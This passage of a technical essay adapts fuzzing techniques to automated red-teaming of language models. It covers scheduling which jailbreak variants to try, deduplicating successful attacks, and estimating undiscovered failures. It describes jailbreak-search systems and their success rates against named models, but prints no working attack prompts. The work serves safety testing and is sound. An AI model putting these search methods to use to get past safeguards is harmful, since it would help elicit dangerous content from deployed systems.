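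The trained attacker also responds well to examples and general advice about strategy. To check what training has pruned, a tester can take attack families that were common early in training and rare by the end, ask the attacker for new variants of each, and see whether any still work on the current target.

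## Seed scheduling: choosing which attack to vary next

A tester who worries about deleting the wrong attack can keep them all and vary some more than others. Fuzzers do this through seed scheduling, choosing which seed to mutate next and how many new inputs to make from it, a number called the seed's energy. A low-energy seed stays in the corpus, so the fuzzer can return to it if other seeds stop producing anything new.

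Giving a seed low priority has nearly the same effect as deleting it when the testing budget is small. If a schedule gives a seed one try in every million and the tester can run only 5,000 tries, the seed will almost certainly never be used.

### AFLFast and rarely taken paths

Most of a fuzzer's inputs follow the same few paths through the program. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, ran the fuzzer AFL for ten minutes on nm, a small Unix tool. About 30% of the paths came up only once, while each of the most common 10% came up between 1,000 and 100,000 times. On the common paths, the program often just rejects an invalid file.

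AFL gives a seed roughly the same energy every time it picks it, often about 80,000 inputs. AFLFast, a modified version by the same researchers, uses

energy = min((α/β) × 2ˢ / f, M).

Here α is AFL's own rating of the seed, β is a constant that scales it down, and M is an upper limit. The variable s is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, and f is the number of generated inputs that took the same path as the seed. Suppose α/β is 100 and the fuzzer has picked each of two seeds ten times. If 50,000 inputs have taken the first seed's path and only 20 have taken the second's, the first seed gets about two new inputs and the second gets 5,120.

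Starting with low energy also saves tries. The researchers give the example of a program that crashes only on the word "bad!" and takes a new path for each correct character. Each mutation has a one in 1,024 chance of getting the next character right. With a fixed energy of 65,536, the fuzzer needs about 262,000 inputs to get all four characters right. A schedule that starts with one input and doubles each time needs about 4,100. Wasted tries matter even more in red teaming. At the $0.066 per attack that AMT-X reports for attacker and target together, the fixed schedule would cost about $17,300 and the doubling schedule about $270.

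In eight 24-hour runs on a set of programming tools, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. AFL found six of them, about seven times more slowly, and missed the other three. Böhme and colleagues argue that a schedule changes only how fast a fuzzer finds bugs, not which bugs it can find, because the mutations are the same. That is true without a time limit, but a slower fuzzer can miss bugs when its time is limited.

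AFLFast can miss bugs for the same reason. A seed's energy falls as its path becomes more common, so AFLFast may miss a bug that lies on a common path but takes many tries to trigger. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) describes AFLFast+, which sets a minimum energy. AFLFast+ found a bug that AFLFast missed and was about as efficient.

Favouring rare paths doesn't always help, either. In tests for *PrescientFuzz* (2024), picking seeds at random reached more code than the AFLFast-based default scheduler in LibAFL, a toolkit for building fuzzers. The researchers had first compared their scheduler only with that default, which made its advantage look larger than it was. A new schedule for red teaming should therefore have to beat random choice.

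### Entropic and varied results

AFLFast looks at how common a seed's own path is. Entropic, which Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020), describe in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, looks at how varied the results of mutating the seed are. It measures this as entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Here p₁ is the share of the seed's results that show feature 1, and so on. A feature is a branch in the code combined with roughly how often a run takes it. H is zero if all the results show the same feature, and highest if they are spread evenly across the features. The fuzzer picks each seed with a probability proportional to its H.

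A new seed has no results, so its H would be zero and the fuzzer would never pick it. Entropic avoids this by adding one to every count:

pᵢ = (Yᵢ + 1) / (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + S),

where Yᵢ is the number of the seed's mutants that show feature i, and S is the number of features. Entropic also leaves out common features, because some appear in almost every run and make all the seeds look alike.

Suppose there are four rare features and three seeds. All 96 results from the first seed show the same feature. The second seed's 96 results are split evenly among the four, and the third seed is new. Their entropies are 0.17, 1.39 and 1.39, so the fuzzer picks them 6%, 47% and 47% of the time. It picks the new seed as often as the best tested one until the new seed's results lower its entropy.

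Böhme and colleagues compared Entropic with the existing schedule in LibFuzzer, another widely used fuzzer, on 263 programs for six hours each. Entropic achieved more coverage on 77% of the programs, and at least 10% more on a quarter of them. On about half the programs, it matched LibFuzzer's six-hour coverage within three hours. It had no advantage for the first ten minutes, when almost any seed leads to something new. Entropic has since become LibFuzzer's default schedule, according to a 2023 version of the paper.

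### RandSet draws a new subset every round

Long fuzzing runs can build up tens of thousands of seeds, too many for even a good schedule to give each one much time. AFL++ therefore keeps a reduced set of favoured seeds that together cover every edge found so far, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RandSet* that it rarely uses this set. In one-hour runs, AFL++ instead picked from the whole corpus by weighted random choice in 98.39% of rounds on programs from FuzzBench, a standard benchmark from Google, and in 89.84% of rounds on a group of standalone programs. The conditions for using the reduced set are strict, and AFL++ meets them less often as coverage levels off. The success of AFL++ is therefore weak evidence for concentrating on a fixed subset during a run.

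RandSet does use a subset, but draws a different one each round:

1. Put all the seeds in random order.
2. Go through them once, keeping each seed that covers something the seeds already kept do not. Stop when everything is covered.
3. Mutate the newest seed in this subset.
4. Go back to the full corpus and repeat.

In the earlier distillation example, MoonLight always drops seed C because A and B cover everything C covers. RandSet leaves C out only if A and B both come before it, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so it keeps C in two thirds of rounds.

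RandSet covers frontier nodes, which are blocks of code that have run but lead to at least one block that has not. There are fewer of these than edges, so fewer seeds can cover them all. RandSet is also much faster than the greedy algorithm because it goes through the seeds once, while the greedy algorithm has to search the corpus again for every seed it picks. RandSet slowed AFL++ by 3.93% on the standalone programs and 1.17% on FuzzBench.

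Xie and colleagues compared RandSet with ordinary AFL++ and with three versions of AFL++ that always use a reduced set of seeds. One version chooses the set with a greedy algorithm like MinSet's, another uses the built-in rule that AFL++ usually ignores, and the third runs afl-cmin every five minutes. The coverage tests used 19 FuzzBench programs and 15 standalone programs, with ten 24-hour runs each. The bug counts come from five runs on the Magma benchmark.

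| Method | Corpus kept: FuzzBench / standalone | RandSet's average coverage gain: FuzzBench / standalone | Magma bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++, whole corpus in most rounds | No fixed subset | 3.57% / 16.58% | 41 |
| Greedy subset | 14.58% / 12.27% | 7.28% / 9.49% | 38 |
| Built-in subset | 16.88% / 15.35% | 9.55% / 17.52% | 39 |
| afl-cmin | 42.99% / 47.31% | 10.46% / 50.54% | Not tested |
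| RandSet | 5.99% / 4.03% | – | 48 |

The bug counts are the most relevant result for pruning. The two fixed subsets led to fewer bugs than the whole corpus, while RandSet's changing subsets led to seven more, even though each one was smaller. RandSet also mutated a wider range of seeds than any other version on 28 of the 34 programs. On libxml, for example, it mutated 10,325 different seeds, compared with 6,985 for AFL++ and 1,436 for the greedy subset.

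RandSet also uses frontier nodes, which the fixed subsets don't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redrawing. The Magma totals combine results from separate test programs, some of which use the same library, so one bug may count twice.

A few programs also account for much of the coverage gain. RandSet covered 124.7% more edges than AFL++ on exiv2, a program that reads image data. If the 16.58% is a simple average over 15 programs, exiv2 accounts for half of it. On FuzzBench, the median gain is only about 1.3%. On lcms, a colour-management library, AFL++ had the higher average because it got past a few difficult conditions in two of its ten runs. Ten runs are too few to tell whether RandSet is less likely to get past such conditions.

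RandSet can still leave a seed unmutated forever. A seed that reaches no frontier node never enters a subset, even if a bug remains in the code it runs. A seed that does enter may also never be mutated, because RandSet mutates only the newest seed in the subset. If A, B and C joined the corpus in that order, RandSet would mutate C in two thirds of rounds, B in the rest, and A never. Picking at random from the subset would give all three a chance of being mutated.

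### GPTFuzzer's tree of prompts

Schedules for language models mostly favour attacks that have already succeeded. A standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each option the score

average success + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the total number of tries, n is the number of tries for that option, and c sets the weight on exploring. An option with a poor record gradually regains priority, because its second term grows while the tester tries other things.

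*GPTFUZZER* (2023) uses rules of this type to choose which prompt template to rewrite next. It arranges the templates in a tree, with the initial ones at the roots and each new template below the one it was rewritten from. The schedule searches down the tree, balancing branches that have worked against branches it has rarely tried, so related templates can gain or lose priority together.

This rule did best in a comparison with several others. UCB applied without the tree came second, and taking turns did much worse. With the tree, the best template succeeded on 60% of harmful questions, compared with 29% when the system took turns. The best five templates together succeeded on 87%, compared with 59%. These results are from 2023, and the success rates favor templates that work on many questions, so a template that exposes one unusual failure would count for little.

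### Adaptive Instruction Composition

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, schedule the components of attacks instead of finished prompts. Their system, developed at the bank Capital One, uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million possible combinations.

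In each trial, the system picks 500 combinations at random. A small neural network predicts each one's chance of success, μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. The system then draws a random score for each combination,

score ~ N(μ, σ²),

from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It gives the combination with the highest score to an attacker model, which writes the prompt. The target answers, a judge marks the result, and the network learns from it. This method, known as Thompson sampling, lets an unfamiliar combination win through its high uncertainty even if its predicted success is low. Fuzzing researchers had tried it earlier, in *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), while *Greybox fuzzing as a contextual bandits problem* (2018) took a related approach.

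The network's inputs are embeddings of the request and the tactic, so a success raises its predictions for similar combinations. A pruning filter would avoid those combinations because they are similar.

Zymet and colleagues mainly compared their system with WildTeaming, an earlier system that combines the same ingredients at random. They tested two settings of their own system, one that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. Each method made 10,000 attempts. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between successful attacks.

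| Target | Method | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Exploratory | 3,626 | 3,021 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Aggressive | 5,673 | 2,613 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 876 | 864 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploratory | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-70B | Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.35 |

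Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting had almost three times as many successes as the exploratory one, but on 20% fewer requests. It averaged about four successes per request. The exploratory setting is therefore better for a tester who wants to know how many different requests the target will answer. It also beat random choice on both the number of successes and the number of requests that succeeded. The pattern was the same against Llama-3.3-70B.

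In the aggressive setting, successful requests became more alike as the run went on. Against Mistral-7B, their average similarity rose from 0.15 in the first 500 successes to 0.33 at the end. Using three tactics per attack instead of one reduced this tendency and raised the number of different successful requests in that setting by about 40% on both models tested, although total successes fell.

An attack that works only rarely still has little chance of a second try if the first one fails. The system blocks combinations that have succeeded, to avoid repeating them, and leaves unsuccessful ones available. But over 10,000 trials it considers only about 5 million of the 672 million combinations, so it would rarely encounter an unsuccessful one again. The system would usually record an attack with a 5% chance of eliciting a failure as unsuccessful, which would also lower the predictions for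 similar attacks.

A separate test used the 400 goals in HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per goal. The system achieved every goal at least once against Mistral-7B and 93.4% of them against Llama-3-70B. The strongest competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, achieved 97.6% and 67.2% respectively, but those figures come from an earlier paper. With so many attempts per goal, occasional judging errors could also inflate these rates.

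None of these tests measured severity. In the exploratory run against Llama-3-70B, mental health was the largest category of successful requests, at 24%. In one published example of a successful attack, a target agrees that exercise can replace therapy, and this is scored the same as any other failure.

Training the network on one model can help it choose attacks on another. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25% of attempts on Llama-3-70B without further learning, compared with 9% for random choice and 45% for a network trained on Llama-3-70B itself. A tester could therefore partly train the network on a cheap model before paying for queries to an expensive one, although this would not help find failures that only the expensive model has.

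### Which rules suit fewer and noisier tests

LibFuzzer with Entropic runs a program 10,000 to 100,000 times per second, according to the 2023 paper. Zymet and colleagues needed 10 to 12 hours for 10,000 attempts, a number the fuzzer matches in a second or less. The fuzzer also records each path exactly, while a judge's verdict on one sampled answer is inexact. The scheduling rules differ in how well they work with fewer tests and less exact results.

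| Scheduling rule | What the system must record | Use in red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Least-used attack first | Number of tries for each attack | Works unchanged |
| New random subset each round (RandSet) | Labels for each attack, such as risk and tactic | Works without frequency counts |
| Past success (UCB, Thompson sampling) | Judge's result for each try | Works, but tends to abandon rare failures |
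| Rarely taken paths (AFLFast) | How many attempts drew each kind of response | Needs a new record and a way to group responses |
| Varied results (Entropic) | The same counts, kept separately for each seed | Needs many tries per seed |

The archives described earlier store attacks and their scores, but not how many attempts led to each kind of response. AFLFast's f is a count of this type. A tester could add one by grouping the target's responses, but f would be very large for refusals, so AFLFast's formula would give almost no energy to any attack in that group, including one that works once in 20 tries.

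Entropic's formula does a poor job of telling seeds apart when samples are small. Suppose a tester sorts responses into 50 kinds and tries each seed 20 times. The formula adds one to the count for each kind, and these 50 added counts outweigh the 20 real results. A seed that draws the same refusal every time therefore still gets 85% of the maximum entropy, while a seed that draws 20 different kinds of response gets 98%, so the schedule would treat the two almost equally. With only five kinds of response, the repetitive seed's score falls to 41% of the maximum, but such broad groups would hide many of the differences that matter. Entropy also rises when a target gives varied but harmless answers, which are little evidence of whether an attack is close to working.

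Rules based on past success need only the judge's results, which red-teaming systems already have. The danger is how quickly they give up. Take a simple form of Thompson sampling that starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that a family's random score beats a known trick that works half the time is

(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹.

That is one in 16 after three failures and one in 2,048 after ten. If only one of the family's 50 variants works, there is an 80% chance that it isn't among the first ten tried. The schedule would then almost never pick the family again, even though it hasn't deleted anything.

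Judging errors make it harder to distinguish an attack that rarely works from one that never does. At the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, an attack that never works would appear to succeed 2.3% of the time, and one that really works 3% of the time would appear to succeed 4.5% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 1,000 queries to each. Errors that vary by type of attack are worse, because the schedule will favour the types that the judge tends to flag wrongly. Zymet and colleagues used the same judge, Llama Guard 2, to train their network and to count successes in their main comparison, so some of the gain they found there may come from such errors. Their HarmBench test used a different judge for the final count.

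Random redrawing keeps a family in the search because it doesn't depend on past success. If all 50 variants in a family have the same labels, each new subset contains one of them, chosen at random. A tester who queries the chosen variant each round has a 64% chance of having tried any particular variant after 50 rounds, and a 95% chance after 150. If one random variant is kept permanently, the chance stays at 2%. Taking turns is faster than redrawing, since it reaches every variant in 50 rounds, and it requires only a count of tries.

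A tester can combine these rules by choosing most queries based on past success and reserving the rest for the least-used attacks, much as AFLFast+ sets a minimum energy. With 5,000 queries and 2,500 untried stored attacks, reserving a tenth of the queries would be enough to try 500 of those attacks. A single working variant among the 2,500 would then have at least a 20% chance of being tried, even if the success-based queries no longer included its family.

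## Counting distinct failures and estimating those not yet found

A campaign that ends with 200 successful attacks may have found anywhere from one to 200 weaknesses in the target. Testers therefore merge similar successes before reporting them, as fuzzing teams do with crashes. But poor grouping can hide a failure the search has already found, and deleting the repeats removes evidence about failures it hasn't found yet.

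### Grouping crashes by stack trace

When a program crashes, it is usually partway through several functions that called one another. The list of those functions is the call stack. A stack hash turns the most recent entries, often three to five, into a short code, and crashes with the same code count as one bug.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) gives an example of how stack hashing can count one bug twice or merge different bugs. Functions f and g both call format, which corrupts a piece of text and passes it to prepare. Prepare then passes the text to output, where the program crashes. A hash of the top three stack entries covers format, prepare and output, so it correctly treats crashes that began in f and g as one bug. A hash of five entries also includes f or g, so it counts the bug twice. A hash of two entries covers only prepare and output, so it would merge this bug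 with any other that corrupts the text before prepare receives it.

Stack hashing assumes that similar crashes have similar causes. Klees and colleagues tested this assumption on one program, cxxfilt, although the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes the assumption as untested. They collected 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, then ran every input on 812 later versions of the program to find which code change stopped each crash. Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs.

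AFL treats a crash as unique if it uses a new edge or lacks an edge that all earlier crashes shared. Across all trials, this rule gave a total of 57,044 unique crashes for the nine bugs, while stack hashing with three entries gave 595. Such counts can also make comparisons between fuzzers misleading. AFLFast produced significantly more unique crashes than AFL, but the difference in actual bugs was not statistically significant.

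Splitting one bug's crashes into many groups wastes reviewers' time, but merging the crashes from two bugs can hide one of them. About 16% of the stack hashes matched crashes from more than one bug. The table shows four of the nine bugs.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with no other bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 |

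A tester who keeps one crash per hash is certain to keep a crash from eight of the nine bugs, because each of the eight has at least one hash of its own. The tester could miss G, the rarest bug, because both of its crashes share a hash with crashes from other bugs. Not every rare bug is at risk, since bug I caused only ten crashes and still had four hashes to itself. *Igor*, a later study by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, also reports that coverage rules and stack hashes both inflate the number of bugs and merge unrelated ones.

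Some fuzzing tools compute two hashes for each crash. The coarse one uses only function names, and the fine one adds line numbers and the whole stack. A reviewer can group crashes by the coarse hash, then use the fine hash to check whether a group contains more than one bug.

### Merging jailbreaks into tactics

A jailbreak leaves no stack trace, so red-teaming researchers usually group attacks by the similarity of their embeddings. A well-known example is WildTeaming, the system that supplied the requests and tactics for Zymet and colleagues' experiments. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), GPT-4 identified the tactics in 16,854 harmful prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. This produced 105,438 entries, each with a short definition. The researchers merged entries whose definitions were similar, using a threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. They compared definitions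 because entries with very different names sometimes described the same tactic.

They also used this threshold to count distinct successes. Each method got 30 tries per harmful request, and two successful attacks counted as different if their similarity was below 0.75. They measured how often a method found at least one, two, three, four and five distinct successes, then averaged the five rates. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, now an old model.

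| Method | Attack success rate (share of requests) | Average rate for one to five distinct successes | Similarity of all successful attacks | Tactic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93% | 88% | 0.53 | 55 |
| PAIR | 94% | 60% | 0.53 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 19% | 0.97 | 36 |

The methods have almost equal ordinary success rates but differ greatly in how many distinct attacks they find. AutoDAN's 19% is about what a method would score if it found one success for nearly every request and never more than one.

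The other methods rank differently for repetitiveness in the last two columns. AutoDAN's attacks are nearly identical by embedding similarity and PAIR's are varied, yet AutoDAN's contain more kinds of tactic. AutoDAN starts from human-written prompts, and a single prompt may combine many tactics. A tester could therefore report either method as more varied, depending on the rule used to group attacks.

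Klees and colleagues could check their crash groups against bug fixes, because two crashes that stop after the same small change probably have the same cause. A developer could try something similar by training the target model to refuse one attack and seeing which others stop working. This would be weaker evidence of a shared cause, because retraining changes a model's behaviour much more broadly than a small edit changes a program.

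### A severe failure behind a mild example

Clustering attacks by tactic groups them by how they work, so one cluster can contain very different harms. The same role-play trick might produce a rude joke in one case and dangerous technical advice in another. If a cluster holds 20 successes and only one is severe, a reviewer who reads one at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. Reading three raises the chance to 15%.

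Choosing the most typical attack in the cluster may be worse than choosing at random, because the severe answer may be unusual. Choosing the attack with the highest judge score helps only if the score measures severity rather than the judge's confidence that the answer breaks a rule.

A safer report groups successes by both tactic and type of harm, and gives the most severe answer and the number of successes in each group. The tester has to rate the severity of every success, but doesn't have to query the target again.

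The number of distinct failures alone also doesn't show how severe they are. Wei and colleagues measure a discovery rate, the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, which counts a mild failure the same as a disastrous one. They also report the distribution of severity scores and have experts audit a sample for false positives.

### How judging errors change the count

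*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the standard it is meant to apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks company policy. An attack success rate is only an estimate of how often attacks meet that standard. A count of distinct failures is also only an estimate, and errors can distort it even more.

In a campaign of 5,000 attacks in which 200 really work, the judge would catch about 153 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 110 of the others, at the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured. False alarms would make up 42% of the apparent successes. Their share of the distinct failures could be even higher, because real successes often exploit the same weakness and fall into a few groups, while false alarms may have little in common, so many of them could form groups of their own.

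Adding a second judge can remove most false alarms. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, show that when two judges are used in sequence, the strength of their combined evidence is the product of their individual strengths, provided their errors are independent. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would reduce the 110 false alarms to about three, while one that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would leave all 110.

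But the second judge would also reject about 36 of the 153 real successes, leaving 117 of the original 200. A tester looking for rare failures should therefore use this judge to decide which attacks a person reviews first, and should keep the ones it rejects.

Noumi and colleagues also warn against recording an attack as failed when the judge couldn't evaluate the answer. This mislabeling biases all later figures, especially for the most evasive and severe answers. For example, a judge model might refuse to assess an answer because it is so harmful. Such cases need their own label and a human reviewer.

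### What repeats reveal about unseen failures

Once the tester has sorted the successes into kinds, they can use the count of each kind to help estimate what the search has missed. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. If every kind has appeared many times, a new one is less likely to turn up soon.

The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher, which his assistant I. J. Good later published. It is

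chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of successes and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

To see why this works, let p be the share of successes that belong to one kind. The chance that this kind appears exactly once in n successes is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it is absent from the first n successes and appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the first expression by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which nearly equals the second when p is small. Summing these chances over all kinds gives the estimate.

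A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds remain unseen:

unseen kinds ≈ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction.

The table applies both formulas to a campaign with 200 successes of 30 kinds, before and after the tester deletes the repeats.

| | Repeats kept | Repeats deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 200 | 30 |
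| Kinds seen | 30 | 30 |
| Kinds seen once | 12 | 30 |
| Kinds seen twice | 6 | 0 |
| Chance that the next success is of a new kind | 6% | 100% |
| Unseen kinds (Chao1) | 12 | About 420 |

A tester who keeps the repeats can expect about one new kind of failure in every 17 further successes. At least 12 kinds probably remain to be found, because Chao1 is designed as a lower bound. If 4% of attacks succeed, finding the next new kind takes about 417 queries. Deleting the repeats makes the results meaningless, because the estimated chance that the next success is a new kind is then always 100%, whether the search has just begun or has found nearly everything.

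*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) proposes a correction that treats a high share of observed kinds seen only once as a warning sign. As that share rises, it moves the estimate of unseen kinds towards the middle of the possible range. In this example, the share is 40% with the repeats and 100% without them. The correction makes the estimate without repeats less extreme, but can't recover the information that the tester deleted.

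Even with the repeats, 6% is a rough figure. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound by Herbert Robbins that keeps the average squared error below 1/n for a sample of n. With 200 successes, the typical error could be as high as 7 percentage points, and lowering that limit to 1 point takes 10,000 successes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a different bound to study invented facts. For a sample of 200, it puts the error below about 36 points with 95% confidence. Both bounds cover the worst case, and the estimate is often much closer. In a simulation in *The Fuzzing Book*, 2,000 draws gave an estimate of 40.1%, and 41.2% of the next 1,000 draws were new.

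Judging errors can inflate these estimates because false alarms can be mistaken for rare kinds of failure. If three of the 12 kinds seen once were false alarms, the estimated chance of a new kind would fall from 6% to 4.6%, and the estimated number of unseen kinds would fall from 12 to about seven. Splitting one kind into several also inflates both estimates, while merging rare kinds into common ones makes the search look more complete than it is.

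In Zymet and colleagues' random baseline against Llama-3-70B, 876 successes covered 864 different requests. At least 852 of those requests must have appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next success would involve a new request was at least 97%. The small number of repeats shows that the search had found only a small part of what the model would answer. A list of the 864 requests without the number of successes would not have shown this.

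### STADS and searches that learn

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing. Ecologists had long used them to judge how many species a survey had missed. In Böhme's version, each input is an animal and each path through the program is a species. The Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next input will take a new path. When a fuzzer has found no bugs, this is also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, because that input would have to take a new path. This assumes that safe runs and runs that expose a bug never share a recorded path.

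In one example, Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was less than one in a million.

The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. The total implied by Chao1 fell from about 6,370 at 12 hours to about 5,200 at 24 hours, which suggested that AFL had already found 98% of the paths. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. A tester who stopped after a day would have expected to miss about 100 paths but would have missed about 300.

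This can happen because the formulas assume that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same, whereas AFL changes those chances by saving useful inputs and mutating them. Böhme calls this adaptive bias. A fuzzer may seem to have found nearly everything, then produce one input that opens up a new part of the program. In another test on the same library, the forecast after ten minutes was that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it covered 83.3%.

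Böhme's main test used six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. The average error in the estimated number of paths fell below 10% within 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But nobody knew the true number of paths, so Böhme compared each estimate with the one from the end of the same run. The error had to shrink as the run approached 100 hours, even if the final estimate was wrong. A fairer test compared forecasts with the paths AFL later found. After 18 hours, forecasts for the next 30 minutes to four hours had an average error of at most 2%. Researchers were still looking for a good way to check estimates of the total when *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed a new method.

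Böhme argues that adaptive bias fades over a fuzzing run because AFL changes its corpus only when it finds something new, which happens less and less often. This doesn't apply to an attacker that keeps learning from its successes. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that in three runs, the variety of attacks on a given behaviour, measured by the spread of their embeddings, fell by 37% to 39% by the twelfth round. The success rate stayed above its starting level, and the attacker increasingly relied on hypothetical framing. The true decline may be smaller, because the researchers chose when to stop based on the results, and the drop was smaller among attacks of equal length.

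A collapse like this makes the search look complete. If an attacker repeats three tricks until it has 200 successes, no kind has appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That estimate may fairly predict what this attacker will do next, but it isn't evidence that the target has no other weaknesses. Zymet and colleagues' aggressive setting, with about four successes per request, looks much closer to complete than their random baseline, although it reached only 188 more requests.

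Even with a fixed attacker, the estimate covers only attacks that attacker can write. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee for fuzzing to adversaries with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. Likewise, a red-teaming estimate from a small attacker model gives little assurance against a stronger one.

Language models also break STADS's rule that the same input must always belong to the same species. For unpredictable programs, Böhme treats the source of randomness as part of the input. A red-teamer can do this by counting each response to an attack as a separate draw. The draws must still follow a fixed sampling plan, because giving extra tries to attacks that look promising biases the estimate in the same way.

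### Comparing two separate searches

Another way to estimate what is missing is to compare two searches. Suppose one finds 30 kinds of failure, another finds 20, and 10 of these are the same. The second search then found a third of the kinds the first one did. If it also found a third of all kinds, there are about 60 in total. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many they catch again.

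The figures from WildTeaming allow a rough calculation. One collection of conversations contained 2,526 clusters of tactics and the other contained 3,903. Together they had 5,688, which implies that about 741 were in both. The estimated total is therefore

2,526 × 3,903 / 741 ≈ 13,300,

so the two collections may have contained fewer than half of the tactics in use. This takes each cluster as one tactic, and small changes in the grouping would alter the overlap.

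The method also assumes that the searches are independent. Popular jailbreaks spread online, so they are likely to appear in both collections, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two red-teaming systems that start from the same public list of tactics would have the same problem. If the systems deliberately explore different categories, their results overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

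*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites two earlier uses of capture-recapture. The first was to estimate how complete a security audit of language models was, with each approach to the audit treated as a separate search. The second was to count labelling errors found by several judge models, but the ranges, though valid, were too wide to be useful. These are the closest precedents so far. Red-teaming studies don't yet seem to use Good-Turing or Chao1 to estimate the failures they have missed.

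Pruning can also undermine this method. If both searches use the same filter, they discard the same kinds of attack, so their results may overlap heavily even though both miss the same failures. If the second search rejects anything that resembles what the first found, there is no overlap to measure.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

All these methods need at least some successes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues start from prompts that appear to fail, and use their elicitation probabilities to predict how strong the most successful prompt in a much larger set will be. They convert each probability p into a score,

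ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest score among n prompts should follow a straight line:

highest score ≈ c + d × ln n.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger values of n. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a standard distribution in the theory.

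If the line gives the strongest of 100 prompts a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of causing a failure, and the strongest of 1,000 a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The method predicts the same factor for every further tenfold increase, so the strongest of 10,000 prompts would have an exponent of about 2.67, or one chance in 460, and the strongest of 100,000 would have one chance in 60. A test with 1,000 prompts might therefore indicate a serious risk even if it found no failures.

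The researchers tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities.

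The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger test sets gave better results, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to only ten scores depends heavily on which prompts the sample includes.

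A smaller test, closer to ordinary red teaming, sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

They also used the forecasts to choose between two attacker models, a cheap one that can write many prompts and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Across 223 combinations of budget and price, the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, so the forecasts are most useful when a wrong choice would matter most.

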